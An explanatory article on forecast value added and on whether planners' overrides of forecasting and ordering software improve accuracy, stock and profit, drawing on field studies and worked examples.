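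Gilliland's definition of FVA allows any performance measure, including bias. INFORMS's *Business forecasting effectiveness* (2011) warned that measuring only accuracy misses chronic over- or under-forecasting and the range of likely outcomes. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, measured both accuracy and bias across about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Companies that report a single FVA figure usually base it on accuracy and leave out bias.

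### The argument over whether to use it

Foresight (2023), a journal for working forecasters, ran a special feature in which supporters of the method discussed its problems. In *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added*, one of them, de Kok (2023), wanted to change the formula, the error measure and the way companies separate products whose errors behave differently.

Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, is more hostile. He accepts FVA as a one-off reality check for overconfident planners but rejects it as a routine. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, which sells a rival approach. Its software calculates orders from probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of possible demand instead of one number, and the company argues for automating forecasts and orders completely. He is therefore criticising a measure of work that his employer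 wants to automate, but his arguments still need an answer.

The most important limitation of forecast value added is that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily make more money. Lokad's *Show me the money* (2024) gives the example of a meeting that raises a forecast from 50 units to 55. The higher figure proves more accurate, but the supplier sells only in lots of 50, so the most profitable order may be one lot either way. The meeting would then have taken up staff time without changing the order. Foresight describes a simulation by Johann Robette in which better accuracy also did not guarantee any financial benefit, and much of the effort to improve forecasts was wasted.

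Accuracy can also understate what an override is worth. In June the planner's override had a forecast value added of zero, because her forecast of 1,600 jars was 350 too high and the software's forecast of 900 was 350 too low. Suppose the wholesaler had bought the whole month's coffee in one order, and that a lost sale costs £2 and a leftover jar costs 20p to keep until it sells. The software's error would have cost £700 and the planner's £70. Doherty's objection is correct here, and it favours the planner.

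Gilliland had already conceded part of this in a passage from his 2010 book that Doherty quotes, where he asks whether a one-point improvement is worth the cost of an analyst who reviews every forecast. Chybalski (2017), in *Forecast value added (FVA) analysis as a means to improve the efficiency*, distinguishes the accuracy of a forecasting process from its efficiency, which weighs benefits against costs. Vandeput wants companies to record the time each team spends alongside its FVA. Doherty objects that such advice still starts from accuracy and adds money later, when money should come first. But to start from money, a company must estimate sales it never made and orders it never placed, and few keep the records to do so.

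Doherty next argues that if a marketing manager raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales then go up, FVA can't show that the slogan was the reason. He concludes that there are only lucky and unlucky changes. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A manager who beats the software month after month is useful even if nobody can prove why, and a long enough record can make luck an unlikely explanation. Doherty cites Gilliland's hypothetical case of a consensus meeting that made the forecast worse in 11 weeks out of 13. If the meeting were equally likely to improve or worsen the forecast each week, a record that bad would come up only about once in ninety tries. FVA can't show whether the manager's success will continue after conditions change, but a record of the manager's reasons would help with that.

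Doherty also uses that meeting to argue that routine FVA creates waste. Gilliland's advice was to investigate why the meeting did harm and then let management decide whether to fix or abolish it. Doherty would skip the investigation and put the effort into the software. He points to the M5 competition, in which entrants forecast Walmart's sales and the 50 best methods all used machine learning. That result is good evidence about which software to buy, but it is not much evidence about overrides, because the contest compared forecasting methods with each other and not with planners who had news of a coming strike or a cancelled promotion.

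Foresight printed five commentaries alongside the critique, and their titles show that the method still had supporters. Jeff Baker called FVA the gold standard for collaborative forecasting, and Igor Gusakov offered an "apologia". Sologubova (2024) defended its continued use in *FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable*. *Using FVA the Right Way* (De Kok, 2024) and Vandeput's *How to Properly Leverage FVA* discussed how to apply it well.

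The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Gilliland and Doherty both want companies to stop paying people to make forecasts worse. According to Lokad's account of a conference panel later in 2024, Vandeput largely agreed that forecasting will become fully automated, and disagreed mainly over how soon and how much accuracy matters. In practice, the two sides differ on how long to keep measuring. A single study goes out of date when the company replaces its software, since an override that improved on exponential smoothing may make a better model's forecast worse. Repeating the calculation after each such change, and perhaps once a year otherwise, would avoid most of the waste Doherty describes.

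## Whether overrides make forecasts more accurate

Researchers who apply this subtraction to company records find that planners improve forecasts only slightly. The broadest evidence comes from *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), in which Fildes and two colleagues reanalysed roughly 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Those studies had used different questions and measures, so the researchers applied one method to all the data. Overrides reduced error and bias for just over half of the SKUs. Cuts usually helped, especially large ones, while increases were more likely to do harm.

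Results varied so widely between companies that a company can learn very little about its own planners from the pooled figure. Fahimnia and colleagues, quoting an earlier version of the analysis, give ranges across the data sets of 16.5 to 84.4 percent for improvements in accuracy and 37.5 to 77.5 percent for improvements in bias, presumably as shares of SKUs.

Just over half is also close to what chance would produce. A planner who tossed a coin to decide whether to move each forecast up or down by a few jars would improve about half of them. But a count of SKUs doesn't measure how much accuracy each one gained or lost, and one large correction before a supermarket promotion can remove more error than a hundred small changes add.

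### Increases and cuts at four companies

The most detailed figures on direction come from the 2006 working paper on three manufacturers and a retailer. For each one-period-ahead forecast, Fildes and colleagues compared the software's error with the error after the forecasting meeting. They removed the most extreme 2 percent of errors before averaging.

| Forecasts that people changed | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
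|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, cut | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, cut | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Cuts to the forecast improved accuracy at both kinds of company, on both measures. In the 2009 journal version, Fildes and colleagues again reported that increases were less likely than cuts to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction.

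The manufacturers' increases raised the mean error by 10.5 points but lowered the median by 2.6. A typical increase brought the forecast a little closer to sales, but a minority of very large mistakes outweighed these modest gains and raised the mean. In about 34 percent of the increases, planners raised the forecast toward actual sales but stopped short, which always reduces the error. In another 32 percent they went past actual sales, which can reduce or add error, depending on how far they went. In the remaining 34 percent, sales were below the software's forecast, so any increase added error. These wrong-way increases added 22 points of error at the median and 44 on average.

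The mean is more worrying for a wholesaler because the warehouse has to hold the surplus from the few enormous mistakes, and small improvements to a hundred other forecasts don't free enough space for it.

Part of the gap between increases and cuts arises because percentage errors are biased against planners who raise forecasts. Counting how often overrides moved the forecast the wrong way avoids this bias, and the gap shrinks but remains. At the manufacturers, 34 percent of increases and 28 percent of cuts were in the wrong direction. At the retailer, 51 percent of increases and 21 percent of cuts were.

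Fildes and Goodwin reported that the manufacturers' changes lowered the mean error by 3.6 points overall, and that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned increases. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3.6 points are an average over all 7,405 forecasts that people changed, while the 20 points match the average gain on the 3,392 cuts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts, the gain with increases banned would be about 9 points, still more than double the actual gain. But Fildes and Goodwin called a ban unrealistic for most companies, and it could leave a wholesaler short of coffee during a half-price offer.

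The retailer's increases look far worse than the manufacturers', and 83 percent of them were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, not how much would sell. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550, because 550 in stock would cover all but the busiest weeks. Forecast value added treats this as a mistake, although the staff raised the number on purpose. The practice still caused problems, because the staff called the result a forecast, so colleagues could take it for the most likely level of sales, and because they had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable.

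Other forecasters also mix up the two tasks. Fahimnia and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when the company's service-level target was high, although the target does not affect how much customers will want.

Forecast value added is always zero for forecasts that nobody changed, so it doesn't capture errors that planners missed. The manufacturers' planners left 3,174 forecasts alone, and the median error of these was only 13.6 percent, so they mostly chose well. But the mean error was 60.5 percent, and using the previous month's sales as the forecast would have reduced it to 37.5 percent. The planners had let through a small number of forecasts that were far too high, some of which they should have caught by checking the previous month's sales.

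### Large and small changes

At the manufacturers, planners' large changes to the software's forecast were in the right direction more often than their small ones. The working paper splits the changes at the median size and counts how often sales were above the software's forecast after an increase, or below it after a cut. Small increases were in the right direction 55 percent of the time and large ones 74 percent. For cuts, the figures were 63 and 79 percent. Fildes and colleagues reasoned that planners make a large change only when they trust their information and otherwise hedge with a small one. At the retailer, small increases were in the right direction only 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

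In other studies, the size of an override is a less reliable guide to whether it helps. Baker, a consultant, studied 703 overrides at a sporting goods retailer for a 2018 MIT thesis. He found that the smallest quarter made little difference and that larger cuts tended to help. Larger increases made the forecasts worse even at the median, which he attributes to pressure to match the company's financial targets. In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) found across six data sets that smaller adjustments produced smaller changes in performance, for better or worse.

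The four companies in the working paper mostly used simple statistical methods. Khosrowabadi and colleagues studied 2019 forecasts at a European retailer that used machine learning software supplied by an AI company. Planners there often made large increases, many of which were inaccurate. They made large cuts less often but more accurately. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy. Increases went wrong more often than cuts even with more capable software, so the pattern is hard to attribute to exponential smoothing.

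### Why increases go wrong

Fildes and colleagues blame optimism. People who plan a promotion expect it to work, and so do the sales staff in the meeting. The researchers tested one rival explanation, that planners were right about an event but wrong about its date. If so, a planner who had raised a forecast too early should usually have been right the next month. Instead, 33 percent of the changes that followed a wrong-way change were also wrong-way, about the same as the rate for all changes. Among increases that followed a wrong-way change, 43 percent were wrong-way, which is higher than usual.

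Optimism is hard to separate from incentives. One of the manufacturers preferred to forecast high, although its forecasters said that accuracy was an important goal. In a study of a car-parts retailer, the pressure was to go lower instead. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, 7 percent of managers' overrides for company-owned stores were cuts, compared with 37 percent for independently owned stores, in line with what the owners wanted. Those cuts led to worse decisions, because managers often chose not to stock a part that would probably have sold.

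So cutting a forecast isn't safer in itself. Cuts do well in companies where most people want a higher number, probably because a planner needs a good reason to argue for a lower one. Baker thinks colleagues in his own case questioned downward changes more closely than upward ones.

A third explanation is that planners see patterns in chance movements. Fildes and Goodwin heard at one company that sales had risen two months earlier because customers were stocking up before a price increase. The same customers had not stocked up before the previous year's increase, which the forecasters attributed to high interest rates. Both stories may be true, but people who can explain every movement will adjust too often. The working paper cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful adjustments even while a display showed that the changes were costing them money.

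The company records support this explanation only in part. Changes that followed the latest movement in sales improved forecasts the most, whereas they should have done the most damage if planners had merely been chasing noise. These changes cut the median error by 6 points after a rise in sales and by 12 after a fall, while changes against the latest movement made little difference. One reason may be that the software was poorly set up. At both the food manufacturer and the retailer, repeating the last period's sales compared well with the planning system's forecasts, so planners who followed recent sales were using information that the system had underused.

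### Whether planners know something the software doesn't

Companies keep planners largely for information the software lacks, but in the 147,000 forecasts Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners used it effectively. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, say one such cue is a large error in the previous forecast. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers react more strongly to errors when the forecast comes from AI.

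Relevant information can mislead forecasters. In two experiments reported in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, participants received the software's forecast, the average increase in sales from promotions, and further information in words and numbers. The further information distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted it.

A planner can therefore know something useful and still make the forecast worse. The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues sets out the exact condition, using data from the spare-parts chain where merchants could override the forecasts that fed the stock software. Call the software's error *e* (its forecast minus true demand) and the merchant's change *h*. Then:

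variance of the final error = var(*e*) + var(*h*) + 2 × cov(*e*, *h*)

The covariance is negative if the merchant tends to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But the changes also add variance, var(*h*), because people misjudge amounts and sometimes guess. The merchant therefore reduces the variance of the error only if the covariance is below minus half of var(*h*).

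At the spare-parts chain, var(*h*) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the merchants' changes reduced the error variance by about 1,770 (2 × 2,065 − 2,361). The changes hardly moved the average forecast, so the reduction can't have come from correcting a steady bias in the software. The merchants therefore knew, to a useful degree, which individual forecasts were wrong.

### What planners' own choices hide

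Most of the evidence so far comes from forecasts that planners chose to change, and they don't choose at random. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, warns that companies may give difficult cases to particular reviewers, so a link between overrides and errors doesn't show that the reviewers caused the errors. At the retailer in the working paper, staff picked out bad forecasts to cut and reduced their mean error from 40.9 percent to 28.5 percent. The forecasts they left alone had a mean error of 19.3 percent, so comparing only the final errors would wrongly suggest that the cuts did harm.

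Forecast value added avoids this problem by comparing two forecasts of the same sales. But it can't show what would happen if planners reviewed twice as many forecasts, or if one planner took over another's products. Ranking planners by this measure is risky for the same reason, since the planner with the worst software forecasts has the most to correct.

Recorded sales can also depend on the override. If a planner cuts a forecast from 900 jars to 600 and the wholesaler stocks only 600, it can't sell more than 600. The lower forecast then matches recorded sales exactly, even if shops wanted 900. Raising a forecast doesn't limit sales in this way, so some of the measured advantage of cuts over increases may not be real. This effect is probably small at companies that seldom run out of stock, and Fahimnia and colleagues had seen no service level below 85 percent in consumer goods.

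An experiment can avoid the problem of choice if the company, not the planner, decides which forecasts people may change. Kesavan and colleagues did this at the spare-parts chain with 17,476 SKUs. The software worked alone on some SKUs, and merchants could override it on the rest. The two groups started with similar margins, stock levels and suppliers.

The researchers compared the mean squared error, which squares each miss so that large ones count for more. For established products it was 2.26 with the software alone and 2.25 with the merchants, who had overridden about 80 percent of those SKUs. The overall difference was near zero, but merchants seem to have reduced the error on high-margin established products and increased it on low-margin ones. Neither effect is clear-cut by itself.

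For growing products, the error was 5.98 with the software alone and 2.35 with the merchants. This is the largest gain in the experiment, but the percentages in the appendix imply that the software handled only about 75 growing products alone.

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a different experiment at a large consumer goods company that supplied an online retailer in China. The company's machine-learning system produced forecasts in six steps, and 15 experienced forecasters could intervene. The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 SKUs to three arrangements. The software worked alone on 873. For 746, people could intervene at the two main steps, where the system estimates the retailer's share of demand and then weighs the supplier's forecast against the retailer's own. For the other 269, a smaller group because the work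 took so much of the forecasters' time, people took part in all six steps.

After 50 weeks, the forecast errors were as follows. New products are those that had been on sale for less than six months.

| Products and forecast period | Software alone | People at two steps | People at six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
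| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For established products, some human involvement improved forecasts two weeks ahead, and full involvement improved forecasts thirteen weeks ahead. For new products, full involvement roughly doubled the error. Revilla and colleagues attribute this to the short sales history of new products. People tend to read trends into a few noisy weeks, while the software can use patterns across the whole product range.

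One reason for caution is that the results come only from the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic had upset shopping habits in China. The smallest group also contained only about 70 new products, if they were as common there as in the whole sample. The 13-week figures are harder to interpret than the two-week ones, because the researchers' description of the measure could fit a ratio of forecast to sales, where 100 percent would be perfect. Finally, the experiment tested how much people should take part in making a forecast, which is a broader question than whether they should change a finished one.

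The result for new products also conflicts with other evidence. Merchants at the spare-parts chain helped most with growing products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at the car-parts retailer improved on the model when historical data were limited or conditions uncertain. AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions which is best in predictive analytics* adds that generalist analysts there made better overrides than specialists who worked only on inventory planning.

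A third case is Canyon Bicycles, which renews its range every season and so has little sales history for its current bikes. Nair and Huchzermeier (2024), in *Predictably Unpredictable?*, found that a machine-learning forecast had 24 percent less error than the experts' forecasts. Adding the experts' forecasts to the model cut the error by a further 14 percent, because they contained information the model lacked.

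On balance, this evidence indicates that human knowledge improves forecasts most where sales history is short. How a company uses that knowledge may explain the one contrary result. At Canyon, the model set the weight given to the experts' forecasts, whereas people in Revilla and colleagues' third group had six chances to change the forecast themselves.

### Correcting planners' changes

If planners' changes contain information but are usually too large, a company can keep part of each one. The 2006 working paper tests two ways to do this. The simpler method, which comes from Blattberg and Hoch, takes the average of the software's forecast and the final forecast, so it halves every change. The other fits a formula to past results:

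sales = *a* × software's forecast + *b* × planner's change

If *b* is 0.6, sales have typically moved by 60 percent of what planners expected. In June, the coffee planner's increase of 700 jars would then shrink to 420. With *a* at 1, the forecast would be 1,320 jars instead of 1,600, much closer to the 1,250 that shops bought. Fildes and colleagues fitted separate formulas for increases and cuts on roughly the first 80 percent of each company's data, then tested them on the rest. These are the mean errors in the test period:

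| Forecasts that people changed | Software | Planners | Half of each change | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, cut | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, cut | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving the planners' changes improved accuracy for increases but reduced it for cuts, which had generally been too small. The fitted formula did better than the planners in every row. For the manufacturers' increases, though, its mean error was only about the same as the software's, so by that measure the companies could have done as well by ignoring every increase. The median error is more favorable to the planners, at 21.0 percent for the software and 18.9 percent for the corrected forecasts.

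Fildes and colleagues also corrected the adjusted forecasts for bias in their larger collection of data, which again improved them. But some planners' changes need little correction. At the spare-parts chain, the variances above imply that the best value of *b* for the merchants' changes was 2,065 ÷ 2,361, or 0.87. Multiplying their changes by 0.87 would have reduced the variance by about 1,810 instead of 1,770, a gain too small to justify the effort.

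Another idea is to stop planners from making small changes, which Fildes and Goodwin had called generally a waste of time. The pharmaceutical company was spending about 80 hours of managers' time a month on 17 forecast review meetings. In the test period, removing the smaller half of the manufacturers' cuts left the median error almost the same but raised the mean from 29.8 to 36.0 percent. Most small cuts made no difference, but a few prevented serious errors, and a rule based on size would have removed those too.

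Baker built a classifier to predict which overrides would help. It uses the software's past accuracy for the product, the direction of the change, and the size of the change relative to the product's normal random variation. Raising a forecast by 30 jars means little if sales usually vary by 100. The classifier was right about 80 percent of the time, but the value of that result depends on how often overrides failed. If 70 percent of them did, a rule that always predicted failure would be right 70 percent of the time.

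The working paper acknowledges that automatic correction has its own risks. Planners may put less effort into a number that the software will change anyway, or they may learn to get around the correction. A planner who knows that the system keeps 60 percent of her increases can get the 700 extra jars she wants by asking for 1,167. And if training makes her less optimistic, a formula fitted to her old habits will cut her forecasts too much.

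*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a method called human-guided learning, which gives the planner's judgment a weight while the model is being trained. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this method was more accurate than ordinary adjustment and than statistical correction of people's judgments. Because the software produces the final forecast, a planner can influence every forecast without making an override.

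## Whether overrides improve orders, stock and profit

A better forecast benefits a company only if it leads to a better order, so the more useful test of an override is its effect on stock and profit. Few researchers have run that test, because an order is much harder to score than a forecast. Once June is over, the coffee wholesaler can compare both the software's forecast and the planner's forecast with actual sales, but it can observe the resulting stock and profit only for the order it placed.

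Suppose in August the warehouse holds 400 jars, the planning system proposes an order of 450, and the planner cuts it to 300. By the end of the month all 700 jars are gone. If shops wanted 700, the extra 150 would have stayed in the warehouse, and her cut saved £30 at 20p a jar. If shops wanted 850, the cut lost 150 sales worth £2 each, or £300. The wholesaler would record 700 jars sold in both cases.

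An order also affects later orders. Because the planner ordered less, stock falls to the reorder level sooner, and the system may propose another order within days that reverses most of her cut. To value the override, the wholesaler would have to simulate several weeks of stock levels as if she had accepted the system's original order.

### Replaying the past

One way to do this is simulation. The analyst starts from the real opening stock, enters the order the software proposed, and uses each week's demand to work out how much the company would have sold, how many sales it would have lost, and how much stock it would have had left. The analyst then applies the ordering rule to the remaining stock to get the next order, and repeats the process.

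Suppose the wholesaler tops up its stock to 250 jars every Monday and the delivery arrives the same day. The planner expects a rush in the second week and adds 100 jars for that week.

| Week | Shops want | Software alone: stock | Lost sales | Left over | With 100 extra jars: stock | Lost sales | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 250 | 0 | 50 | 250 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 320 | 250 | 70 | 0 | 350 | 0 | 30 |
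| 3 | 150 | 250 | 0 | 100 | 250 | 0 | 100 |

If each lost sale costs £2 and each jar left at the end of a week costs 20p, the software's orders cost £170 and the planner's cost £36, so her override saved £134. Her 100 extra jars raised the total ordered by only 70, because the software's next weekly order was 30 jars smaller.

This calculation works only because the wholesaler knows that shops wanted 320 jars in the second week. If a manager had blocked the override, the wholesaler would have recorded sales of 250, and an analyst who treated those sales as demand would have calculated a £20 loss from the override instead of a £134 gain. Replays based on sales records therefore undervalue increases wherever stock ran out.

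Replays also repeat any mistakes in the stock records. If the system lists ten jars that someone has broken or stolen, it won't reorder them. A shop manager who sees the empty shelf and orders by hand is right, but a replay that uses the same record will show plenty of stock and count her order as waste.

Companies use such calculations mainly to develop ordering software. *ORPR* (2025), on the Chinese online retailer JD.com, describes using actual past demand to work out what the orders should have been, then training a model on the answers. *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels* (Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim, 2016) instead used simulation to examine people's changes at the European spare-parts business of an electronics manufacturer. The company's software set an order-up-to level for each part, the amount each order should bring the stock back up to, and managers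 could change it. The study covered 1,813 SKUs and 4,419 changes, and compared what had happened with what would have happened if managers had left the levels unchanged.

*On the Effect of Combination of Statistical and Judgemental Stock Control Methods*, a related simulation, also used about 1,800 SKUs from an electronics company. Combining the software's method with managers' judgment seemed to improve stock control, mainly by reducing the money tied up in stock, which is modest support for the managers. The company in the 2016 study treated every delivery as taking nine weeks, so a replay on that assumption can't measure the benefit of raising a level because one supplier was running late.

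Economists sometimes model the people who place the orders as well. Aguirregabiria and Guiton (2023), in *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, used two years of daily data on 634 store managers at a large chain to estimate a model of how they order, which can be used to compare their ordering with ordering by headquarters. The managers' decisions differed significantly, so an average for the chain would describe few of them. The comparison depends on how accurately the model explains each manager's orders.

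### From accuracy to stock

Under the electronics company's rules, a change to a forecast could cause a much larger change in target stock. At the end of each month, the software averaged the last 24 weeks of demand for a part. For the most important parts, it multiplied that weekly average by 19 to cover eight weeks of safety stock, nine weeks of delivery time and two weeks between orders. For the next class of parts, it used 12 weeks of safety stock, so the multiplier was 23. Raising a weekly forecast by 10 units would therefore have raised target stock by 190 or 230 units.

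Whether an override raises profit depends on the stock rule as much as on the forecast. Suppose the wholesaler's software forecasts 1,000 jars for a month in which shops want 900, and the planner changes the forecast to 850, halving the error from 100 jars to 50. If the wholesaler orders exactly the forecast, the software's figure leaves 100 jars over, at a cost of £20, while the planner's loses 50 sales, at a cost of £100. If the wholesaler also holds a safety stock of 100 jars, the software's figure leaves 200 jars over, at a cost of £40, and the planner's leaves 50, at a cost of £10. Her override therefore loses £80 without the safety stock and saves £30 with it.

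Researchers have found a similar gap in company data. *The effects of integrating management judgement* examines changes to forecasts for slow-selling products at the British branch of an international drug company, and scores them on both accuracy and stock control. In *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication metrics*, Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan (2010) argue that companies should always evaluate forecasting methods that feed an inventory system on both measures. Looking back on this work in *Judgement and supply chain dynamics*, Syntetos, Georgantzas and colleagues say that forecast accuracy alone could not explain stock performance, and that the stock benefits were of a different order of magnitude from the accuracy gains.

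That finding supports neither side of the argument over forecast value added. The researchers noted that a small gain in accuracy can bring a large benefit in stock, so a company that dismissed its planners because they improved forecasts by only a point or two might lose money. Another company might pay planners for gains in accuracy that don't improve its stock.

Buyers can also override orders, and this can cancel an override to the forecast. A buyer may change an order because of a price rise or a shortage, without expecting demand to change. In a small firm, the buyer may also know that the forecaster always aims high. If the forecaster raises a forecast from 1,000 jars to 1,100 and the buyer cuts the order by 100, the company records two overrides but orders what the software proposed. The company could not then judge the forecaster's effect on stock from her effect on accuracy.

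### Testing overrides at random

A company can avoid guessing at the outcome it didn't observe by choosing at random which overrides take effect. Say the wholesaler's planner proposes 200 overrides a month, and the company carries out a random 100 and blocks the others. If the products in the first group earn £52 each on average and those in the second earn £50, the overrides were worth about £2 each. The company doesn't have to count lost sales separately, because they already lower the profits of the group where they occur.

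If profit has a standard deviation of £40 across products, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about £5.70, so a gap of £2 could easily be due to chance. To reduce the standard error to £1, the wholesaler would need 3,200 overrides in each group, which would take 32 months at 200 overrides a month across both groups. The test must also run longer than the nine-day delivery time, because until then stock depends on orders placed before the test began.

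*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports on an experiment at an American chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software forecast demand for every part in every store, using local car registrations, the weather and each product's history, and flagged weak sellers for removal. According to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article from George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer, the merchants who chose the stores' stock rejected more than half of these flags and kept the parts. The overrides in this experiment were therefore decisions to keep stocking a part, not changes to the size of an order.

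For each part, the company followed the software in about 15 percent of the stores, picked at random, and the merchants in the rest. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts, but the main analysis used only the 4,397 that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores. That left about 542,000 part-store combinations.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. This figure is based on the profit on each flagged part in each store, so it doesn't mean that the whole chain would have earned 5.77 percent more without the overrides. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent for parts whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the great majority of the range.

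Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the growth result to how people get new cars repaired. During the warranty period, dealers do the repairs and buy parts straight from manufacturers such as Bosch. The chain has no sales history for those parts, but its merchants hear from the manufacturers' staff which ones are selling. The researchers' later experiment on forecasts was consistent with this explanation.

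The growth result depends partly on a few very profitable parts. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme 2 percent of profits, the merchants' gain on growing parts shrank by about half or more, though it remained clearly positive. The evidence for an overall loss was weaker when the yearly cost of holding stock was set at 30 percent of a part's cost instead of the company's 25 percent. The split between new and old parts held in every check, and it is more useful to a company than the average, because a chain that banned overrides over the 5.77 percent overall loss would also give up the gain on new parts.

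Prices are easier to test than orders, because a new price takes effect at once. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where algorithms set discounts and category managers can override them with larger ones. The researchers assigned similar products to the same experimental condition, so that customers were less likely to switch between a product whose discount had been blocked and a close substitute.

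The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only managers' price changes from the half that Zalando's own forecasts rated worst. Over 15 days, revenue fell by 60 percent and profit rose by 237 percent. The profit increase is so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have made a loss. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every change. On the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38 percent and profit showed no statistically significant change. Blocking the better-rated half of the changes reduced profit.

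So Zalando could predict reasonably well which overrides were worth accepting. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, though, and two weeks is a short time in fashion, since a coat that doesn't sell in that time may need a deeper discount in March.

### Store managers and automatic orders

The car-parts chain judged its merchants by profit after subtracting the cost of holding stock. A company that leaves out a cost can mistake a good override for a bad one. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues looked for such costs in five stores of the supermarket chain whose managers brought orders forward to quieter days.

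How far the managers moved orders depended on the size of a case compared with average sales, the shelf space, the variety of products, how uncertain demand was and how badly the system had allowed for the season. The researchers inferred that the managers were considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the chance to sell more by keeping shelves better stocked, both of which the software ignored.

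Suppose a store is due 300 cases on Saturday, when its staff have time to shelve only 200. The manager has 100 cases delivered on Thursday instead, which adds £5 in stockholding costs but avoids £60 of overtime. If the chain scores her on stock and shortages alone, her change counts as a £5 loss, even though it saves £55 once wages are included.

Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a rule that changed the software's orders in the way the managers usually did. It beat the managers, spreading the shelf work more evenly with about the same number of days of stock. The lesson for designers is to treat a consistent override as a sign that the software is missing a cost, and to add that cost so that managers needn't make the same correction every week. But the researchers inferred the managers' reasons from the kinds of products whose orders they moved, and managers who simply wanted less work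 on Saturdays would have produced much the same pattern.

Recent trials of automatic ordering have usually compared whole ordering processes, which makes it hard to isolate the value of overrides. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) studied a chain that introduced order recommendations in some shops and left the rest unchanged. The software based its recommendations on a simple moving average, and managers could override them. Service levels improved by 2.9 percent without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5 percent less time on ordering each day.

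For popular items, managers often ordered earlier or in larger quantities than the software recommended. In interviews, they said they expected a rise in demand that the software had not yet detected. They tended to postpone orders for slow sellers because they feared overstocking. Li and colleagues conclude that this discretion complements a simple algorithm. That is plausible, but the chain had no comparison group of shops where managers could not change the software's orders, so the 2.9 percent is the combined effect of the software and the managers.

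*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a summary of another field experiment with store managers, describes their decisions less favorably. The managers delayed orders that the software recommended, rushed to place orders it didn't recommend, and inflated quantities. They departed most from the software's advice when that advice was most precise, and followed it more closely when demand was hard to forecast and their own judgment would have been most valuable.

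*AI vs. human buyers* explains that buyers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, could override the algorithms' recommendations before the company began testing a system whose orders were final. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes a comparison of the buyers and the system at Tmall Mart, Alibaba's online supermarket, from August 2020 to November 2021.

The algorithms did best with slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes. During the pandemic, the products managed by people had larger orders and more sell-outs. When every retailer wants stock, suppliers take longer to fill large orders and deliver a smaller share of them. One of the algorithms allowed for this, for example by assuming that an order of twice the normal size would take 30 percent longer and arrive 20 percent short. A replay with fixed delivery times would miss this effect and make panic buying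 look like good preparation.

The researchers, three of whom worked for Alibaba, estimated that for goods with $10 million in daily sales the algorithms could add $19 million or $31 million a year to profit, depending on the version, or about 0.5 or 0.8 percent of sales. By the end of the study, algorithms were replenishing more than half of Tmall's products. People continued to handle the top sellers and frequently promoted products, which require coordinating with marketing and talking to suppliers.

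In a game, researchers can see every outcome that a company can't. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 classroom participants order stock for three products, based on real demand data. Each player was randomly assigned a different arrangement for each product. The score is profit on a common scale.

| Who decided the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
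| A person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| A person, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

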